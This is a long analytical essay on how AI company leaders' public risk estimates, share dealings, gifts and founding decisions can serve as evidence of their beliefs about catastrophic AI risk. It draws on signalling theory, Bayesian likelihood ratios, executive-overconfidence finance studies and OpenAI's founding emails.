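# What AI leaders' personal actions reveal about their beliefs on catastrophic risk

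## How an action can be evidence of a belief

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Researchers have argued about it for decades, and the people who run the leading AI companies now discuss it too. Several of them assign a sizeable probability to catastrophe while their companies continue to build AI. Their real opinions would be useful to know because they see unreleased systems and employ many of the people who study them. But what the public thinks they believe could also affect their money, their reputations and how they are regulated.

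An observer who distrusts what AI leaders say can look at what they do, including which companies they found or leave, whether they keep or give up shares, what gifts and bets they make, and how they prepare for disaster. But people do the same thing for different reasons, which makes it hard to infer a belief from an action.

### What the leaders have said

People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's own probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Asked for his on stage in Washington on 17 September 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). In July 2023 he had told Fortune (2023) that the risk that "this will go wrong" was "maybe 10% or 20%". Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, told an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that there was a 10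 to 20% chance of AI going bad. Some months later Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely AI was to annihilate humanity, and Musk answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years. The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us* reports both remarks. In another 2025 interview, which Gigafact transcribed in *Elon Musk*, he said the future was 80 or 90% likely to be "awesome" and about 10% likely to be something like the *Terminator* films.

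These figures describe different events. Things could go very badly through a war or a dictatorship that most people survive, whereas annihilation leaves nobody alive. Musk gave Cruz a time span, but Amodei gave none. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once estimated the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", which assumes such AI arrives. So nobody can rank Amodei's 25% above Musk's 20%. The rise in Amodei's number since 2023 also need not mean that he has grown more worried, because the wording changed too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, adds that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

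Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is at the other end of the range, and his tone has been dismissive for ten years. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, 2024) reports that when an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". A year later he accused Elon Musk of drumming up "doomsday scenarios" (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'*). In August 2026 he told Axios that he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks that others raise (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). But in an essay published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, he grants the concern that AI could gain enough power to put humanity in peril, and he proposes a balance of power among many competing AI systems as the answer. He gives no probability, but because he grants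 the concern, it would be a mistake to record his estimate as zero.

### The suspicion of marketing

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems aligned with their developers' aims, wrote publicly that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. The post came a few weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw it as either a terrible communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Readers could not tell from the post alone which of these opposite explanations was right.

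Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives warn of catastrophe because the warnings help their industry. When American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, they chose to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Even the nuclear power industry always played down its catastrophic risks. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by pointing to a huge future danger, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes the people building the systems look like the only ones able to control them. He doubts that anyone agreed on this in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that the executives saw that the story worked. His best evidence is their conduct after March 2023, when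 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models and none of them kept to it.

Signing a letter that calls for a pause, then carrying on with the work, is weaker evidence of the signer's beliefs than it first appears. A cynic would do this, but so would someone who thinks a pause would help only if others joined it, and who carries on because they didn't.

Lovely replies that if talk of extinction served technology companies, their chiefs should be spreading it, but at the end of 2024 most of them played it down. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and among the current heads of such firms Lovely found only Musk saying outright that AI threatens human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose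 company Nvidia sells most of the chips, compared the technology to microwave ovens. Zuckerberg had gone further in 2014 and invited Musk to a meeting to try to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Sam Altman's statements over time also fit Lovely's account. If fear helped sell AI, he would have had more reason to spread it once OpenAI had a product to sell, but his warnings softened. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay did not mention the subject. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and tracks what company leaders say about it, notes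 the same softening up to 2025.

This rules out an industry-wide strategy, but not the narrower suspicion that warnings benefited particular people at a particular time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think the danger is very real, suspect this happened around 2015. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an executive could then win attention and some tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue in front of funders who perhaps believed it more sincerely. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, the researcher David Krueger said the concerns are not a corporate publicity stunt because they predate Anthropic and OpenAI by decades, though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate. That history shows that the companies did not invent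 the concerns, but not that any particular executive who repeats them is sincere.

Self-interest is also a reason to discount claims that the risk is small. Zuckerberg argues in his essay against any policy that slows American model releases "even by a month", and someone who wants to prevent such policies benefits if the public thinks the risk is small. None of this shows whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* that a warning can be true whether or not it is profitable.

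### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines "cheap talk", a term from economics, as statements that nobody can verify and that carry no direct penalty for the speaker if they are false. A p(doom) fits this definition closely. If no catastrophe happens, that does not show that a person who said 25% was wrong, and nobody can show that the person privately thought 3%.

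Cheap talk can nevertheless carry information, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver responds with an action that affects them both. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the message can reveal everything if the two want the same thing, but it reveals nothing if their interests are directly opposed. When their interests partly align, the paper shows that the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth.

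The usual classroom version of the model shows how little detail a leader can credibly convey. Suppose the listener considers every value of a leader's true p(doom) from 0 to 100% equally likely. The listener wants to respond to the true figure, while the leader wants a response that would suit a figure ten points higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants. The leader can then credibly convey at most whether the true figure is below or above 30%. On hearing "low", the listener settles on 15%, the middle of the lower range, and on hearing "high", on 65%. A leader whose true figure is exactly 30% wants the listener to settle on 40%. Both answers miss that by 25 points, so this leader is indifferent between the messages, and leaders with lower or higher figures do best by reporting honestly. On a finer scale, leaders would shade their answers upwards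 and listeners would know it, so the answers would not be credible. If the gap between the responses the two sides want reaches 25 points, the listener can learn nothing from what the leader says.

Unlike the listener in this example, real audiences do not know the size of the leader's bias, and Kayser-Bril and Lovely disagree even about its direction.

Actions can be better evidence of a belief when they are costly, but the cost has to be higher for people who don't hold the belief. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are might learn it from their schooling. Schooling can reveal this even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it costs less productive applicants more, in money or effort, which is how *Signaling, Screening, and Information* sets up the problem. Suppose a degree takes four years, raises lifetime pay by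 $100,000, and costs able students the equivalent of $20,000 a year and weaker students $40,000. Able students enrol because their total cost is $80,000, while weaker students stay away because theirs would be $160,000, so an employer can use the degree to tell them apart. If a year cost everyone $20,000, the degree would be just as expensive for able students, but everyone would enrol and an employer could not use it to distinguish between them.

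A great sacrifice is therefore not enough to show what someone believes. Founding an AI company takes years of exhausting work, but founders do that work, and may be rewarded for it, whether they fear catastrophe or expect only profit. Giving up a large block of promised shares is better evidence, because a person who thinks the company is heading for disaster expects to lose less by it than a colleague who expects to be alive and rich in ten years.

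Spence's students also want the employer to see the degree. A leader who quietly buys remote farmland is not signalling to anyone, but the comparison of costs still applies. A private act also has an advantage as evidence, because the leader cannot have done it for publicity.

### The likelihood ratio

The size of the evidence depends on a single comparison. The likelihood ratio of an action is the probability that a person who holds the belief would do it, divided by the probability that a person who does not hold it would do it. An observer starts with some estimate, turns it into odds, and multiplies:

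odds after seeing the action = odds before × (chance that a believer acts so ÷ chance that a non-believer acts so)

"Believer" needs a threshold, for example someone who puts catastrophe at 10% or more.

Suppose an observer starts with a 50% estimate that a leader holds a belief, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that 60% of believers and 50% of non-believers would take some action, perhaps hiring a safety team. The ratio is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, so if the leader takes that action, the odds become 1.2 to 1 and the estimate rises to 1.2 ÷ 2.2, about 55%. Now suppose that only 10% of believers would take some drastic step, compared with 1% of non-believers. The ratio is 10, so if the leader takes that step, the odds become 10 to 1 and the estimate rises from 50% to 10 ÷ 11, about 91%.

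Most believers hire the safety team and very few take the drastic step, but the drastic step is far better evidence because people without the belief so rarely take it. If an observer looks for the drastic step and does not find it, the estimate hardly changes, because the ratio is 90 ÷ 99, or about 0.91.

| Estimate before | After the common action (60% against 50%) | After the drastic action (10% against 1%) | After finding no drastic action |
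|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 53% | 9% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% | 48% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% | 89% |

Nobody has measured these frequencies for the heads of AI companies, and nobody will, because there are too few of them. In a real case both percentages are judgments, and two honest observers can differ by a factor of three. The method still makes them state where they differ. It also guards against the most common mistake, which is to notice that an action fits the belief without asking how likely someone who lacked the belief would be to do the same thing.

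An action with a high likelihood ratio for one threshold may be useless for another. For example, an action may distinguish people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% from those who put it at 20%, but not those who put it at 20% from those who put it at 60%.

### One choice, many beliefs

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces revealed preference theory to a 1938 paper in which Paul Samuelson tried to rid economics of utility, which nobody could measure, and work only from people's observed choices. In the theory's strong form, a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. Preferring tea to coffee just means taking tea when both are on offer.

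The standard objection to inferring preferences from choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses *Romeo and Juliet* in a passage that Decancq quotes in *Taking Preferences Seriously*. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He would prefer to elope with her, but he doesn't know that he still can. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) concludes that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs, and that the same preferences lead to different choices when beliefs differ.

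Observers of AI leaders want to infer beliefs from choices. A choice depends on what a person believes, what the person wants and which options are open. An observer can infer the belief if they also know what the person wants, but not from the choice alone, a difficulty known as the identification problem.

People with different beliefs and values can act the same way, so an outsider can't tell from the action alone which ones they hold. Three imaginary founders, Ames, Brook and Cole, all keep building AI. Ames puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and likes the work. Brook puts it at 25%, but thinks it would be 30% if she left the field to less careful rivals, which is the race argument. Cole also says 25%, but does not regard the replacement of humanity by machines as a loss.

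Some real people hold views like Cole's. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI systems took over and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* counts him among the "cheerful apocalyptics". In an account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Google co-founder Larry Page fell out with Musk over the same question and called him a "specieist" for siding with humans.

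Revealed preference works well for studying shopping because, as Beck notes, models of consumer choice usually assume that buyers have all the relevant information, so the models can ignore differences in belief. The economist Decancq likewise observes that most empirical work of this kind deals with situations where beliefs are fixed. With AI, the beliefs themselves are in dispute. Beck argues against some philosophers who have recently defended the theory, but even a successful defence would settle what economists should mean by "preference" without letting an observer infer Brook's 25%. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks even Hausman is too optimistic, because in Berneman's view choices would not reveal preferences even if an observer could take the beliefs as given.

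The problem has no general solution, but it is less severe when an observer has other evidence of what a leader wants or can see which options the leader turned down.

### Would a believer with a family stop?

In almost every discussion of the subject, someone argues that the heads of AI companies do not truly think their work might kill everyone, because they have not stopped doing it. On this view, if they did think so, they would stop for their children's sake, if not for their own.

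The argument needs at least four premises, and the most doubtful is that stopping would make the family safer. Brook does not think it would, and Musk's words suggest that he doesn't either. Musk said in June 2025 that he had held back from AI until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

The leader must also judge the danger to outweigh what success would bring to the same family. Amodei paired his 25% with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", and someone who expects AI to cure the diseases that kill most people may think a terrible gamble is worth taking. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that bridge builders accept far less risk, aiming for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. But even if taking the gamble is reckless, a leader who takes it can still believe in the risk.

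The leader must also mind extinction as most people do, which rules out Cole. Musk's case is stranger. In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

Finally, the belief must be of a kind that guides what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that it often is not. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect to happen to them can differ, and the two hear no grief or horror in Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They acknowledge that this is a guess about other people's minds, but it is an informed one, since they talked to several of the founders beforehand. If they are right, some leaders would agree with a statement of the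 risk but live as if it were false, so whether they believe it has no clear answer.

Selection is a further difficulty. Some people in 2015 did think that controlling a superhuman AI might be as hard as launching a rocket, and Yudkowsky and Soares remark that none of them founded OpenAI. People whom fear would have stopped mostly never became leaders. Suppose that, among everyone able to run an AI company, 95% of those who don't believe in the risk and 60% of those who do would be willing to run one. Learning that a person runs one then lowers a 50% estimate that they believe in the risk to about 39%. Learning that they are still building AI adds almost nothing, because nearly everyone in the job is building it, whatever they believe. The family argument is therefore some evidence, but it should count only once, in the starting estimate, and it falls far short of proof.

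### Four questions for every case

In an interview transcript published by The Singju Post, Michael Froman told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission "all marketing", and asked for specific examples from its products and strategy. Froman was right to ask for examples, and an observer needs to ask four questions to judge any that a leader or an admirer offers.

1. What did it cost? The useful figure is the difference between the cost to a believer and the cost to a non-believer, measured against what the person has. A gift of $10 million from someone with $100 billion is one ten-thousandth of the fortune. Bets do best on this count in principle, since the odds put a price on the belief.

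2. Which danger does it address? A remote house with a year's food would help in a pandemic or a period of civil disorder. It would do little against misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend, if that system were powerful enough to overcome everyone else. An action can be excellent evidence of fear and poor evidence of this fear.

3. Who else does it? This is the practical way to estimate the lower half of the likelihood ratio. If property developers and film producers with the same wealth buy the same shelters and sign the same giving pledges, the AI leader who does so has shown little about AI.

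4. What other motive explains it? Tax, publicity, a quarrel with colleagues, the wish for control and plain ambition all produce actions that look like conviction. The rival motive does not have to be the true one. If it would have been enough by itself to bring about the action, a non-believer would probably have acted the same way, and the ratio sinks towards 1.

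## A method that works in finance: reading executives' beliefs from their own shares

Financial economists have spent two decades inferring chief executives' beliefs from how they handle their own shares. They have detailed records of holdings and trades for hundreds of executives, and can check those beliefs against later share prices. Nobody has comparable data on AI leaders and catastrophe, but the finance research is a good guide to what an observer would need.

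### Why a cautious executive cashes in early

Large companies often pay their chief executives partly in stock options. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option, and it typically lasts ten years. Executives can use their options only after a waiting period called vesting, usually about four years. Suppose an executive can now buy 10,000 shares at $100 each and the price has risen to $167. By exercising the options and selling the shares, the executive can make a profit of $670,000 now. Waiting might bring a larger profit, but the executive will make nothing if the price falls back to $100 and stays there.

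An outside investor with the same option would do better to wait, because the right to delay has some value and the investor can spread the risk over other holdings. But the rules forbid a chief executive from selling the options or betting against the company's shares, and the executive's pay, reputation and next job all depend on the same company. A cautious executive should therefore exercise the options once the shares have risen far enough, and economists can calculate roughly how far that is. An executive who waits longer probably expects the price to keep rising.

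In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2005) used this reasoning to measure executives' beliefs, starting with 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They assumed that executives had an ordinary dislike of risk and held about two-thirds of their wealth in the company. Such executives should already have exercised at least part of an option if, in its fifth year, the shares stood more than 67% above the option's fixed price. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they failed to do so at least twice. Of the 113 executives who had two or more such chances, 58 met this definition. The main result held for thresholds between 50% and 150%.

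A simpler rule, called Longholder, picks out any executive who still held an option in its final year. The median option of this kind let its holder pay $100 for a share worth $353, and under any reasonable version of the benchmark, the executive should have exercised it sooner. A third rule picks out executives who kept buying their own company's shares.

### What the optimists did with their companies

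If these rules detect a real belief, they should also predict decisions unrelated to the executive's own options. An executive who overrates the company will think its shares are too cheap and dislike raising money by issuing new ones. Such a person should invest eagerly when the company has spare cash and hold back when it does not. Malmendier and Tate found that, for each extra dollar of cash flow, companies run by executives who had repeatedly passed the 67% benchmark invested about 23 cents more than other companies, after adjustments for size, ownership and other differences. Among Longholders, the effect was clearest in the companies that most needed to issue shares to pay for their plans.

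*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007; journal version 2008) reports a second test, based on acquisitions. To count as a Longholder here, an executive also had to hold an option when the share price was at least 40% above the option's fixed price at the start of its final year. Across 394 companies, Longholders made at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in charge (108 of 662), compared with 11% for other executives (343 of 3,249). The odds were 1.65 times as high for Longholders. Wayne Huizenga of Blockbuster, who held options to the end, made seven acquisitions in seven years. J. Willard Marriott, who never held options to the end, made none in fifteen years at Marriott International.

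Investors liked the Longholders' deals less. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares lost 0.90% relative to the market if a Longholder was in charge and 0.12% otherwise.

These differences are reliable across hundreds of executives, but they are weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that an executive is a Longholder, then sees the executive make an acquisition. The likelihood ratio is 16 ÷ 11, or about 1.5, so the estimate rises only to about 59%. Observers of AI leaders have to judge people one at a time, often from a single action.

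### Ruling out other motives

Executives can hold options for reasons other than misplaced optimism, which is the same identification problem as before. Malmendier and Tate dealt with it by asking what else an executive with each of those other motives would do.

The most serious alternative explanation was inside information. An executive with good private news about the company has reason to wait, but that news would change from year to year, and the decision to hold would change with it. Malmendier and Tate found instead that the same executives tended to hold repeatedly. Among executives with no earlier late exercise, 32% held past the benchmark, compared with 64% of those who had done so once before. Well-informed executives should also have profited by waiting. On average, the Longholders would have earned slightly more by exercising a year earlier and buying an index of large American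 companies, although the difference was small enough to be chance. The investment result was also just as strong among executives who had lost money on at least one option by holding it too long.

Signalling also fails to explain why these executives held their options. If they were signalling their company's good prospects, and investors believed them, investors should have welcomed their acquisitions, but they marked the shares down instead. Delaying exercise does postpone a tax bill, but that doesn't explain why the executives took over other companies or bought more shares in their own.

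A high tolerance for risk would explain why Longholders exercised their options late, but not why they tended to avoid paying for acquisitions with new shares when the market valued their company modestly, or why investors reacted badly to their bids. They were not simply neglecting their finances either, since more than 68% had made other transactions in their personal portfolios in the two years before their options' final year.

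Malmendier and Tate acknowledge that other motives also affect when executives exercise their options. They argue that mistaken optimism fits all the results, while each rival explanation fits only some. They could argue this only because they had observed several kinds of decision by the same executives.

### Checking the measure against the press

Malmendier and Tate also checked the measure against how the press described the same executives. They searched *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *Business Week*, the *Financial Times* and *The Economist* for articles calling an executive "confident" or "optimistic", and compared these with articles using words such as "cautious", "conservative" and "frugal". Executives the press had more often called confident had 1.8 times the odds of making their first acquisition in a given year.

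The two measures had a weak positive correlation. Press descriptions had a correlation of 0.1 with the Longholder label and 0.05 with the 67% rule, where 1 is perfect agreement. Malmendier and Tate reply that both are noisy measures of something nobody can observe, and the correlations are too large to be chance in so big a sample. But a correlation of 0.1 means that one measure accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the other. The press measure also partly reflects the executives' own talk, because in 55% of the "confident" articles the executive expressed the confidence.

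### Later doubts about the measure

Malmendier and Tate found some of the weaknesses themselves. In *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), they rebuilt the Longholder label from two newer databases. The two versions should have picked out the same people, but their correlation was only 0.56, and the source of the error was hard to find. The link with investment persisted in data from 1996 to 2012 but was weaker. An extra dollar of cash flow went with one or two cents of additional investment by Longholders, compared with 13 to 24 cents in the older data, though the two sets of calculations differ in detail.

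The label had also become much more common, covering around 20% of chief executives in the older data and around 40% in the newer. Companies were granting more options, which gave executives more chances to earn the label, and a long rise in share prices may have made more of them optimistic. The label became weaker evidence as it spread. Suppose one executive in ten is badly overoptimistic. If 20% of executives hold options to the end, at most half of those holders can be overoptimistic, and if 40% do, at most a quarter can be.

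Other researchers question what the label measures. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared it with detailed personality assessments of executives. Longholders showed traits associated with overconfidence, but also traits associated with lower ability, and less able executives' investment also followed cash flow more closely. Some of what looked like a belief may therefore have been a lack of skill. *CEO Overconfidence or Stock Mispricing and Growth?* offers an explanation that requires no mistaken belief. When a company has good growth prospects, or the market overvalues its industry, a rational executive may both postpone exercising options and invest more. This objection would be especially serious if the measure were applied to a booming industry such as AI.

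Hill, Kern and White (2014), in *Are we overconfident in executive overconfidence research?*, examined seven indirect measures of executive overconfidence and concluded that they did not agree well enough with one another. Agreement would not have proved the measures right either, because two measures can agree and both be wrong, as Bayat points out in *Does CEOs Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence*.

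The option measure remains useful for comparing large groups, but it does not justify calling a particular executive overconfident.

### Departures from habit

Company insiders may sell shares because they have lost faith in the company, but they also sell to raise cash or spread their risk, and they often buy after an annual bonus. Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012), in *Decoding Inside Information*, found a simple way to separate these routine trades from the ones that reflect what an insider knows.

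American law requires directors, senior officers and owners of more than 10% of a company to report their trades in its shares. Cohen and his colleagues used the reports for 1986 to 2007 to study insiders who had traded in each of the three preceding years. They classed insiders who had traded in the same calendar month at least three years in a row as routine, and the rest as opportunistic. Routine traders made 55% of the later trades and opportunistic traders 45%.

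The researchers then calculated what an investor would have earned by copying each group, buying what its members bought and betting against what they sold. Copying the opportunistic traders earned 0.82% a month, or about 9.8% a year, beyond what the shares' ordinary risks would explain. Copying the routine traders lost 0.20% a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These figures give larger companies more weight. When every company counted equally, the monthly returns were 1.80% for copying the opportunistic traders and 0.43% for copying the routine ones.

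One company in the data, ABC Inc., had two directors, Smith and Johnson (all three names are pseudonyms). Smith had traded every April for years, and in the month after his April 1997 sale the shares rose 3.2%. Johnson had no regular month for trading. After he sold that December, the shares fell 12.6% as the company reported that it was still losing customers and a state government opened a formal investigation.

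Smith would probably have sold in April whether or not he had bad news, so his sale had a likelihood ratio close to 1. A sale in October would have been more informative. Cohen and colleagues tested this by classifying trades instead of people, so a sale outside an insider's usual month counted as opportunistic. The following month's returns differed by 0.94 percentage points between opportunistic and routine trades, both for purchases and for sales.

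An observer who dismisses every scheduled sale as routine can also miss information, because the insider chose when to start the schedule. Cohen and his colleagues cite research by Alan Jagolinzer, which found that insiders who publicly committed to trading on a fixed schedule tended to start selling plans before bad news and end them before the shares did well.

The trades that best predicted a company's future were those of opportunistic insiders who lived near it and were not its chief executive, finance chief or chairman. The study does not deal with AI, but it is a reason not to assume that the most senior person's actions are the most informative.

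### What the method needs

The finance studies depend on four conditions, and AI leaders meet none of them fully.

| Condition | Executives and their shares | AI leaders and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Many people | Hundreds of large companies over fifteen years or more | Missing: a few dozen people at most |
| Repeated choices | An executive can hold, buy or sell every year | Partly missing: gifts and share sales recur, but people rarely found or leave a company more than once or twice |
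| A known benchmark for someone without the belief | A calculated point for exercising options, or the insider's own trading calendar | Mostly missing: no model shows how an unworried leader would act |
| Outcomes that can be checked | Share prices over the following months and years | Missing: a catastrophe would leave few people to check, and its absence would not refute a 10% estimate |

Huizenga might have bought companies because he enjoyed it, but such personal reasons tend to cancel out across hundreds of executives. There are so few AI leaders that one person's family history or quarrel with a colleague can account for the whole pattern.

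Malmendier and Tate needed outcomes to tell optimism from knowledge. An executive might hold an option because of good private news or out of vanity, and the later share price helps to show which. An AI leader's precautions might likewise come from something seen inside the laboratory or from an anxious temperament. Even if the precautions established that the leader's fear was sincere, they would not show that it was well founded.

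Observers can partly make up for the lack of a benchmark by comparing a leader with other wealthy people or with the leader's own past conduct. Cohen and his colleagues made the second kind of comparison using insiders' trading calendars. Buying remote property reveals little about a leader who has done so every few years since long before working on AI, but a first purchase soon after seeing a new system would be worth explaining. Both comparisons are weaker than a calculated threshold because wealthy people differ in many ways and most of their private habits never become public.

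Even complete records of AI leaders' share dealings would mostly show how well they expect their companies to do, not how likely they think human extinction is. Malmendier and Tate point out that their method detects executives who overrate what they themselves can achieve. It doesn't detect optimism about the whole economy, which gives no one a special reason to hold their own company's shares. Extinction risk isn't specific to one company either. If AI kills everyone, an AI company's shares and a fund of other companies' shares become equally worthless, so the choice between them depends on what the leader expects if people survive. A leader who puts extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 30% could both sensibly keep every share. Selling to spend the money sooner would be more revealing, because someone who thinks they may soon be dead has less reason to save.

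## The founding of OpenAI and the motives shown in court

Malmendier and Tate inferred executives' beliefs from their trades because they could not read the executives' private papers. Some private papers from the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, became public when Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued his former partners. They include emails, notes of calls and one private journal, and they offer a rare chance to check what besides fear of AI may have motivated the founders.

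### What the founders wrote in 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get start-up-like pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released in the court case and by the company.

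In June Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November he planned bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was running. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, drafted an announcement citing $100 million in funding. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to say $1 billion and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". OpenAI opened that December. Its leading scientist was Ilya Sutskever, whom the founders had recruited from Google.

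Musk's emails over the next few months show more worry about who would control AI than about AI itself. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of "their one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April he told an aide that no single company or person should control AI's power, and that this was why they had created OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that ten years later he told the jury of a different danger, that AI "could kill us all", and traced OpenAI's origin to the quarrel in which Larry Page called him a "specieist".

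Founding a rival laboratory is a more obvious response to the risk of tyranny, with Google's managers using an obedient AI to rule the world, than to the risk of misalignment. Someone who thought misalignment very unlikely could still have helped found OpenAI to stop Google.

In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out, warned Musk that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

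Early staff gave up money to join OpenAI. The first offers were for $175,000 a year, and the founders added $100,000 the day after the launch, after hearing that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers. One early researcher turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory. Anyone who turned down that much must have wanted something else, but it could have been good colleagues or the freedom to publish as easily as the survival of humanity.

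### The race argument as a decision rule

Altman's first email is an early statement of the race argument, which can be written as a rule for deciding whether to build. Let q0 be the founder's estimate of the chance of catastrophe if they stay out, and q1 their estimate if they build. Let L be how large a loss the founder thinks a catastrophe would be, and G the founder's net personal gain from building, in money, fame or enjoyment.

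Someone who stays out faces an expected loss of q0 × L. Someone who builds faces an expected loss of q1 × L and also receives G. Building is therefore the better choice if

(q0 − q1) × L + G > 0

The table sets L at 1,000 and measures G in the same units.

| Founder | q0 | q1 | (q0 − q1) × L | G | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, expects to help a little | 25% | 24% | +10 | 0 | +10 | Builds |
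| Very worried, expects to help a little | 60% | 59% | +10 | 0 | +10 | Builds |
| Sceptic, some private gain | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | +5 | +5 | Builds |
| Worried, expects to do harm, some private gain | 25% | 26% | −10 | +5 | −5 | Stays out |
| Worried, expects to do harm, large private gain | 25% | 26% | −10 | +20 | +10 | Builds |

The founders who start from 25% and 60% get the same total because each expects to lower the risk by one percentage point. The rule depends on the difference between q0 and q1, not on how high the founder thinks the risk is to begin with. The sceptic also builds, for the money or because the work is interesting. Of the people in the table, only the one who expects to raise the risk has a reason to hold back, and a gain worth more than 1% of L would outweigh it. Most people mind the death of everyone so much that this gain would have to be enormous. For someone like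 the imaginary Cole, who does not regard the replacement of humanity as a loss, L is close to zero, so an ordinary salary would be enough.

Founding an AI company is therefore decent evidence that the founder does not expect to make matters much worse, or stands to gain a great deal, but it is poor evidence of how likely the founder thinks a catastrophe is. Among people with the means to start such a company, nobody knows whether the worried are more or less likely to do it than the unworried. If 5% of the worried and 4% of the unworried would do it, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and an observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the founder was worried should raise that to 56%. If the percentages are reversed, the observer should lower it to 44%.

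A founder who builds at a personal loss reveals more about their beliefs. Suppose someone loses 5 units overall by building, so that G is −5. They will build only if they expect to lower the risk by more than half a percentage point, which means they must put the risk above 0.5% to begin with. The sceptic in the table, who puts the risk at 0.1%, could justify giving up at most 1 unit. So a personal loss shows that the founder put the risk above some minimum, provided that they accepted the loss only to prevent a catastrophe. This is why it matters what OpenAI's founders gained or hoped to gain.

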